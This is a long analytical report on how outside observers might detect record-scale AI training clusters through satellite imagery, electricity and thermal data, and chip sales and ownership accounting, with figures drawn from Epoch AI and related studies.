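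Empty racks also make estimates less certain. An owner normally installs enough cooling for a full building, so a photograph of the cooling equipment can't show how many racks are filled. Reports suggest that operators have filled only about 76% of the racks in the development zone around the Horinger buildings, and Epoch AI reduces its estimates for those buildings accordingly.

Official documents still helped somewhat. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers. But Epoch AI doesn't list regulatory filings among its main sources for Horinger, though it does for Omaha, and there is no permit figure to check the cooling estimate against. The resulting errors are harmless at Horinger, which has less than 3% of the capacity needed to set off the cluster trigger, but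 they would matter a great deal at a Chinese site close to the record.

### How small a site can be

Large data centres are easier to detect because large amounts of heat require unusual equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare sites at several scales:

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a small building |
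| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100 equivalents fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents is hard to distinguish from thousands of ordinary buildings.

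Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Their main evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

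This doesn't establish 10 MW as the limit. If those four were the only small sites in the sample, the classifier was never tested on one between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The success rate also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly label as data centres, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its threshold rests on this single analysis and adds that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

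The computing capacity that fits under a given power limit is also growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, and the difference between the first and third Omaha buildings implies almost exactly that rate. If it continues, a 10 MW site will hold about four times as much computing capacity in three years as it does now.

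Detection is less reliable when an owner tries to hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although it considers 100,000 difficult to conceal. The tripwire's cluster trigger is about thirty times the top of that range, and even the 334,000 H100e needed to double the largest known training run in a hundred days is more than three times the top. The limits of detection therefore matter much more for treaties with low thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten studied, than for a rule about record-sized sites.

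### How early construction becomes visible

Satellite images usually reveal a large site more than a year before it reaches full size. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The 1-year figure was the owner's projection for Colossus 2. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, though part of that time passes before work starts on the site.

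A site's first building can begin operating long before the rest. The first building opened 20 months after land clearing began at Horinger, and 29 months after at Omaha. A site with the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would need about 2.5 GW of IT power to reach the cluster trigger, so it would probably spend many months in partial operation before it got there.

Early satellite images show that a site is being built, but not how large it will be, because the cooling fans are installed late. One building in Omaha had three cooling towers in place less than four months before it opened, and another had fans on two of its towers about eight months before opening. Until the fans are visible, an observer without permits can estimate the site's scale only from the size of the buildings and the cleared land.

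The opening date is also an estimate. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to install and connect the servers. It assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but detailed ones are sporadic. Epoch AI has only five for Omaha and seven for Horinger. A site can grow a lot between detailed images. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's IT power nearly doubled, from 87 to 170 MW, in 98 days in mid-2026.

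Company announcements don't reliably fill these gaps. In October 2024, the developer Khazna said that its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then Khazna had moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026. Epoch AI points out that companies also mean different things by "operational". Some count from the day a site has power and others from the day its chips start working.

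Forecasts based on images and permits have done better, at least for the biggest sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e during 2026, and its latest estimate is slightly higher. Epoch expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but judging by later updates to its database, the site seems to have reached that level only around the beginning of November.

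## What electricity use and heat can show

Electricity records could show how much computing a site actually runs, which is closer to what the tripwire needs than the maximum its cooling equipment indicates. Premise 2 is weaker here because, although a utility can meter a large site very accurately, outsiders seldom see the readings and usually have to rely on documents about capacity.

A site's power capacity can far exceed its consumption. Suppose a site has a 400 MW grid connection and 200 MW of its own gas turbines. Its demand has peaked at 300 MW and averages 220 MW, so it uses 528 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 100 days. An observer who assumed that the site used the combined 600 MW continuously would overestimate its consumption nearly threefold.

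| Quantity | What it measures | Where an outsider might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | The most power the grid can deliver to the site | Connection requests and utility filings, some of them public |
| Installed generation | The most power the site's own generators can produce | Air permits and photographs |
| Peak load | The highest demand in a given period | Utility and grid records, usually confidential |
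| Energy used | Demand added up over time | Meter readings, usually confidential |

Requests to connect to the grid are the easiest evidence to find and the least reliable. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large customers and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. A request for a gigawatt is therefore only a reason to look for a building site. Filings about equipment that a utility is installing are better evidence.

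Even an exact capacity figure overstates electricity use. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### What governments collect and publish

No federal system in the United States tracks electricity use at individual data centres, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. Surveys of utilities' sales tend to record only whether customers are residential, commercial, industrial or in transport.

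Researchers therefore have to estimate electricity use. A Harvard-led study that Grist describes catalogued 403 large American sites and calculated from their power capacity that they consume about 82 terawatt-hours (82,000 GWh) a year. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) models the national total from equipment shipments. Neither method can show whether a particular site was busy last month.

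Utilities know much more than outside researchers about how much electricity data centres use. The Harvard study attributes about 15% of Virginia's electricity sales to the sites it found there. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, estimates that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of statewide sales and the second a share of the subsidiary's sales, and the study covers only the largest kind of site. Still, Dominion can work from its customer accounts, and it has published a combined total for its data centre customers.

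In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began collecting better data through pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that responses to the pilots were voluntary and that it planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

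EIA proposed a national survey on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would go to about 1,400 respondents and cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, and each annual survey would cover the previous year. A 100-day training run could end, and the company could already be using the model internally, before the run's electricity use appeared in a national total.

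Regulators may soon have better information than the public. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American reporting, describes a federally approved plan for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to an existing survey form. The 50 MW threshold is low enough to be useful, because a developer would need eight sites of that size to assemble the 334,000 H100e that could double the largest known training run in 100 days. This assumes an overhead of 1.4 and chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, which gives about 42,000 H100e per site. The register would help an outsider only if its entries were public.

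ERCOT, which operates most of Texas's grid, sent data centre developers more than 250 questions and got answers for 95% of the projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it release their individual answers on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had said they were willing.

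ERCOT responded by asking for each site's county instead of its coordinates, but disclosure remains optional, and a company with a secret project is presumably unlikely to volunteer. ERCOT also won't name the projects that decline, so observers can't use a refusal as a reason to look more closely.

The European Union collects more data about energy use than the United States but publishes little more about individual sites. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use each year to a European database. The public version gives national and EU-wide totals, and the Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

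### What a meter reading would show

Suppose that an observer obtained a reading anyway. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power for 1,475,000 H100e, or about 850 W each. For a cluster of 334,000 H100e with similar chips:

334,000 × 850 W ≈ 284 MW

284 MW × 2,400 hours ≈ 680 GWh

These figures assume that the computing equipment draws full power for all 100 days. A meter at the site boundary would also count cooling and other overheads, raising the total to between 820 and 950 GWh. If the site averaged 60 to 80% of its capacity, the total would be between 490 and 760 GWh. An observer who knew which chips were inside, but not how heavily they were used, would have to treat any reading from 490 to 950 GWh as consistent with the same cluster.

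Even a perfect measurement of electricity use doesn't show what a cluster is computing. The whole of Colossus 2 would use 680 GWh of IT energy in 23 days, whatever the workload. The smaller cluster would use the same amount in 100 days of answering chatbot questions or running hundreds of small experiments.

Energy use also does not determine how much computation the chips performed. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but say that the conversion needs more research and that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The example cluster performs about 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly three times as much at 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, though its power draw might hardly change.

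A cluster's user is just as hard to identify from electricity records, because the account belongs to whoever arranged the supply. SpaceXAI owns the first Colossus site, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, and three companies share Colossus 2. A leaked bill for either site could lead an observer to question the wrong company.

National electricity totals cannot replace readings from the site itself. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives the Harvard study's range as 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. The 31 terawatt-hour spread is about 45 times the IT energy of the run in the example, so the run could go undetected within that uncertainty even if no one tried to hide it.

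A meter reading is better at ruling out a run than confirming one. If a site with 334,000 H100e used only 70 GWh in 100 days, then under the assumptions above, its chips can't have spent those days on a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An observer could then drop that site and investigate another. More frequent readings may reveal more, since some kinds of training make power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern, but they require even closer access to the electricity supply.

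### Why power is a poor substitute for computing capacity

An observer could set the cluster trigger in megawatts to avoid guessing which chips a site has. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, so the same number of megawatts supports more computing capacity over time.

Given Epoch AI's doubling times of 10 months for record power and 7 for record computing capacity, each time record power doubles, record computing capacity grows by a factor of:

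2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7

On these trends, a site with twice the record power would have 2.7 times the record computing capacity. To catch a doubling of computing capacity, an observer would have to look for sites with only 2^(7/10), or about 1.6, times the record power. This lower threshold leaves little room for errors in the power estimate.

Meta's planned Hyperion site would be well above the cluster trigger but would not reach a power trigger set at twice the current record. Epoch AI projects that it will have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, 2.5 times Colossus 2's present capacity, but its projected IT power is 1,632 MW, only 1.3 times that of Colossus 2. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site planned so far, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which is also below the power trigger.

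The figure of 850 W per H100e also goes out of date. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, an observer who still used it in two years would underestimate a new site's computing capacity by about half. Large sites already differ in how much power they need per H100e. Abilene needs about 810 W and New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, needs about 1,270 W, so the same 284 MW could supply 350,000 H100e at Abilene or 224,000 at New Carlisle.

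### Loads that look like AI

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre's demand stays fairly flat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that an analyst with utility records could search for this flat pattern. However, cold stores, telephone exchanges, round-the-clock factories and ordinary data centres have it too.

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest facilities to tell apart from AI clusters, because they are also buildings full of specialised computers. EIA has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW. That is about two-thirds of the IT power of all 99 AI sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list. The mines average about 75 MW each, but some have as much as 500 MW. The cluster in the example would draw 340 to 400 MW including cooling, so a utility's records could easily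 look the same for a large mine.

No cryptocurrency mine comes close to the roughly 2,500 MW needed to reach the cluster trigger, so mines matter mainly for the run trigger. For smaller loads, it would be a mistake to rule out every known mine, because an owner could replace the mining machines with AI chips and keep the same grid connection.

The list of cryptocurrency mines may also have gaps. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that the EIA began surveying mines in 2024 under emergency powers, but ended the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. Any mandatory survey of data centres could face a similar lawsuit.

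### Sites that generate their own power

Grid records can miss a site completely if it has its own power plant. This is a serious weakness for a rule about record-sized sites, because the largest projects are the most likely to need their own plants. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 still include fully off-grid generation. The Harvard study's total also excludes sites with dedicated off-grid gas plants.

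The first Colossus site used mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. An observer with perfect grid data would have underestimated its consumption. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could also deliberately avoid energy monitoring by placing a data centre inside a power plant.

On-site generation leaves other traces. Gas turbines normally need air permits and are large enough to photograph. EIA (2026) is seeking to renew a form that collects state-level inventories of generator permits. But an owner may install more turbines than the permits allow, as happened at the first Colossus site. Neither a permit nor an ordinary photograph shows how many turbines are running.

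### Thermal images

A thermal camera can help tell whether turbines are running, because it records infrared radiation and so shows which surfaces are warm. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial thermal images of the first Colossus site. They showed heat coming from 33 of the site's 35 turbines, strong evidence that the owner was using most of them and not just storing them there.

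Using thermal images to find a hidden data centre is more speculative. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask, but they only propose the method and do not report testing it. They also suggest ways to defeat it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI has used drone or thermal imagery for some of the sites it covers.

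Measuring a site's power from its temperature would be harder still. The same amount of heat can warm a cooling unit a lot or a little, depending on the weather and fan speed. Evaporative towers release much of their heat as water vapour, so they can look cool even while removing a lot of heat. There seems to be no published test in which thermal images alone gave a large data centre's power to within a factor of two.

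Electricity and heat measurements are probably most useful in the tripwire for checking that a site is operating, which the cluster trigger requires. At Horinger, for example, a thermal image might have shown that Building 4 was running before Epoch AI saw its fans turning. One image covers only a moment, so following a 100-day run would take a series of them. Even a site that stayed warm throughout could have been serving customers the whole time rather than training a model.

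## Accounting for chips from factory to owner

A developer can hide what a site computes, but somebody first has to buy the chips, and very few companies make them. An observer can therefore add up the chips sold, subtract those with known owners, and check whether enough are left over for a hidden cluster. For hardware, premise 2 holds fairly well for the total number of chips but much less well for the leftover, which is a small difference between large estimates. This method can reveal an unknown owner, but it would not detect a private training run by a company already known to own millions of chips, because those chips would all be accounted for.

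### Why production can be counted

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three inputs limit the production of AI chips: advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs from which the processors are cut), high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins processor and memory. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

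Chip design is concentrated too. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. The remaining supply was too small for an unknown designer to have made comparable chips in similar numbers.

Epoch AI checks its estimates of chip sales against the supply of packaging and memory. It calculates how much of each the estimated number of chips would need, allows for manufacturing delays, and compares the result with the suppliers' output. If it had overlooked half of Nvidia's chips, a large share of the packaging would have no apparent customer.

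Chips can reach prohibited buyers even when only a few factories make them. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC produced over three million dies for Chinese AI projects, sometimes in violation of American rules. A die is a single piece of processor silicon, and some chips contain two, so the number of finished chips may be much smaller.

### From company accounts to chip numbers

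Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue from AI computing, removes a few per cent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors. Then:

Chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price

Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a test of this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. His figure for the newer Blackwell generation implies 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, a total of 6.84 million, which is about 2% below the 7 million implied by Huang's figures.

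The figures agree less closely on computing capacity. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, Huang's figures come to 11.5 million H100e and Epoch AI's to about 10.65 million. The difference of 0.85 million is more than half the capacity of Colossus 2. Huang's figures are round, so rounding may explain some of the gap.

Estimates for other companies' chips depend on weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates Google's purchases from the revenue of Google's main supplier, Broadcom, and an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its numbers for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed sales volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium 2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

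Assigning chips to owners requires further estimates. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit what each company spends on equipment and buildings. It has better evidence for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, because CoreWeave disclosed that it was running 250,000 of them at the end of 2024. For xAI, Epoch AI mainly uses its own estimates of the two Colossus sites, which draw on satellite images, so the chip balance is not fully independent of those images.

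### The balance at the end of 2025

The full balance is:

Unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips assigned to owners − losses and unsold stock

Epoch AI's sales figures already exclude chips that Nvidia and other suppliers haven't sold. They don't subtract chips that have worn out, but most of the world's AI chips are so new that this probably matters little. Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures:

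| Part of the balance | Millions |
|---|---|
| Total sold | 20.2 |
| Assigned to named companies | 15.7 |
| Assigned to Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

Their paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, about 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The 15.7 million figure is also consistent with H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and adding its estimates of 852,000 H100e for CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI to the five companies' share gives 15.7 million. Anyone who took the units for chips and converted them to H100e could overstate the remainder by up to two and a half times.

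Nobody followed individual chips to their buyers, so Koopmanschap and Barten overstate the evidence when they describe the 15.7 million as traced to their owners. For the largest owners, the figures come mostly from converting shares of Nvidia's revenue into numbers of chips.

If the estimates are right, an unknown party could hold at most the 3.36 million H100e listed under "other owners". Many of these owners aren't secret. Tesla, for example, has disclosed 120,000 H100e, and Epoch AI believes that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips. National computing projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the capacity without a named owner, leaving around a million units. They treat that remainder as a rough limit on the largest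 hidden cluster, which is a reasonable guess that they don't support with a calculation.

### Is the remainder large enough for a hidden cluster?

The cluster trigger is now at 2.95 million H100e, so the answer depends on what the observer subtracts and how old the data are:

| Remainder | Million H100e | Share of the cluster trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All "other owners", end of 2025 | 3.36 | 114% |
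| The same, minus Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips | 2.70 | 92% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's guess | about 1 | 34% |
| All "other owners", scaled to the end of 2026 | 8.4 | 285% |

At the trigger's earlier level of 2.2 million H100e, both of the first two remainders would have been large enough.

The last row is the most relevant to an observer today. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will be around 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. If a sixth of it still has no named owner, the remainder will be 8.4 million. Comparing chips counted in 2025 with a trigger set by a site measured in late 2026 is misleading, because the trigger was much lower in 2025. Based on the trend in record sites, it would have been about 0.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little over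 a quarter of the remainder at that time.

The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. But an error in Nvidia's total sales would not fall entirely on the remainder, because Epoch AI calculates the largest owners' holdings as shares of that total. If Nvidia had sold 10% more chips than estimated, those holdings would also rise by 10%, and the remainder would grow only to about 3.7 million H100e.

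Errors in the ownership shares matter more. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips belongs to other owners, which suggests a total of about 13 million H100e. Each percentage point of error changes the remainder by about 130,000 H100e, so an error of five points would move it to 2.7 or 4.0 million. Epoch AI has adjusted the shares it assigns to Meta, Amazon and Google by a point or two, largely on judgement.

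Bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data recorded that Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been properly subtracted from the "other" category, which inflated that category by around 1 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a web page they visited in May, so their figures probably include the correction.

The balance therefore can't rule out an unknown owner with a cluster at the trigger level. The cost is a better reason to doubt that one exists. A cluster of 2.95 million H100e would need about 1.2 million Blackwell chips, which would cost between $39 billion and $50 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 each. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February to October 2025 was $131 billion, so the buyer would be one of its largest customers. The buyer would also need a site that satellites could photograph.

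Doubling the largest known training run, by contrast, would take 334,000 H100e running for a hundred days. That is a tenth of the end-2025 remainder and would cost about $5 billion in Blackwell chips. The chip balance has little chance of ruling out an unknown owner with that much capacity.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best evidence that large numbers of chips can reach owners nobody has identified. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock. These chips seem to be among the 3.36 million with other owners, since they don't fit in the figures for named companies or official Chinese purchases.

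The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with allegations in court cases and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or left legal supply chains. Epoch AI allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then assumes that the known cases are about a quarter of the total. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000.

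The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%, guided by rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like server smuggling.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's dealer calculation and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e both draw on this study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent.

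The median estimate of the total number of smuggled chips is twice what the example run needs, so a secret project could in principle use smuggled chips, but collecting them in one place would be harder. Reporters describe many small dealers, some handling only dozens of chips a month, though a few known cases were much bigger. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Epoch AI counts that hardware as about 141,000 H100e, which is still less than half of what the example run needs.

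A cluster at the current trigger would have needed more than all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025. China had at most 2.72 million H100e then, counting the 1.12 million bought legally or made in China and the highest estimate for smuggled chips. Its stock has presumably grown since. According to a summary of recent work in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, China has about 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022, including domestic chips. If that share still holds, China would have around 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, and a cluster at the trigger would need well over half of them at one site.

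### Chips that nobody is using yet

Chips can also seem to be missing because they are in warehouses or on lorries. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The assembler then builds and delivers the server, and installation can take further weeks or months. Nvidia's own unsold stock was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

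The delay can be fairly short for a company that plans well. Epoch AI assumes in its model that CoreWeave took about three months to start using its chips in early 2025, but only about five weeks by the end of the year. Even so, about 8% of CoreWeave's computing capacity then was in chips that it owned but hadn't yet switched on.

Because sales grow so quickly, a three-month delay affects a large share of the total. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all capacity ever sold was sold in the last three months. At the end of 2025 that was about 4 million H100e, more than the total for the category of other owners. Comparing total sales with the capacity of working data centres on the same date would therefore show a gap of that size even if every site were known.

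Because of the delay, a sudden rise in sales that no announced project explains would also give an observer weeks or months of warning before the chips could train anything. But this would help only if the observer learned of the sale promptly, and most of Epoch AI's data come from quarterly accounts.

### Tracking chips or watching sites

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that treaty inspectors should concentrate on chips. Better methods for distributed training, which spreads one job over several locations, will let many data centres act as one. A country evading a treaty could then use many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and inspectors looking for a giant building would miss them. Chips are also closer to the activity a treaty would regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain.

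*How to Catch a GPU* offers some support for tracking chips from the factory. Inspectors can follow each chip even if it goes to a site too small to recognise from outside. If a treaty kept new chips out of unmonitored sites, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the treaty began. Rapid growth in the stock of chips makes this more practical, because at 2.5-fold growth a year, chips sold before the treaty would make up only about 16% of the total after two years.

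The best reply is that both papers describe a system with powers an outside observer lacks. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would enter data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the chips could report their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but this would probably require better protection against tampering. An observer with only company accounts can estimate how many chips Microsoft owns, but not where they are or whether they belong to the same cluster. Satellite images can show the location and approximate size of a large site, and often whether it is operating.

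For the tripwire, sites are therefore better to watch than chips, and the chip balance is a check on whether the list of sites is missing something large. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor both, although they expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. An outsider's chip balance, like the cluster trigger, would miss a run spread over many sites, unless the developer had acquired its chips in secret.

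### A comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance. They compare the amount of uranium or plutonium that should be at a facility, according to its records, with the amount they measure there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for."

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so (about 111,000 H100e) may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this. Finding the gap required both import records and a count at the sites. An estimate based on revenue shares would have assigned all the chips to Megaspeed or to a general category of smaller owners.

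Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because an inspector with access can count them. Nuclear plants process much of their material as powders and liquids, so measurement errors can look like losses. But an outside observer can't count chips, and uncertainty about their average price causes much the same problem as measurement error does for nuclear material.

If the observer treated the "other" category as harmless, even an accurate accounting of known buyers' chips would have the weakness Baker describes in inspections of declared nuclear facilities.

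Chips differ from nuclear material in how they can be misused. A state that wants to make a bomb from monitored material has to remove it or process it in a way that inspectors could notice, but a developer can train a secret model on chips that stay in the same racks, under the same owner, as when they were used to answer customers' questions.

### Known owners

Google is the clearest example. Its estimated 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 were 1.7 times the current cluster trigger, though they were spread over many sites. A training run using 334,000 H100e would have taken less than 7% of them. The run would not have changed Google's total holdings or any other figure in the balance.

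Supply to known buyers is also growing fast enough to hide large new projects. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for six clusters the size of the one in the example, and the sales figures don't show how buyers use the chips.

Knowing who owns the chips may not reveal which developer is using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. An undisclosed training run by either company would therefore use chips listed as owned by a company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the largest companies' use of chips into cloud rental, their own AI laboratories, and products such as advertising and search, but says it is unclear which of these uses the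 most chips.

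## How much of a company's capacity could go to one run

A large AI developer could train at twice the largest known scale by reassigning about a fifth of the chips it already uses. Premise 3 is that measured capacity serves one training run. Company accounts suggest that this is rarely true, since developers divide their chips among customers, experiments and several models. But the largest developers now have enough capacity to meet the run trigger with a modest share of it.

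### The capacity of five developers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that each of five leading developers owned or rented at the end of 2025. The last column below uses a figure of 334,000 H100e, which would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share needed for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 19% |
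| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 21% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 28% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 34% |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 53% |

These figures cover chips that were available to each developer, including any that sat idle.

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported of the four that don't rest mainly on known sites, because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. The mix matters because 1.9 GW could power about 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, but about 2.3 million if they were all the newer GB200s. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI meant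 facility power instead of IT power, which would lower the estimate.

OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its capacity. The company reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divides it by the hourly price of renting an H100e. This gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

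The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Both explanations are plausible, but the mismatch between capacity and spending is a good reason to take the estimate's wide interval seriously.

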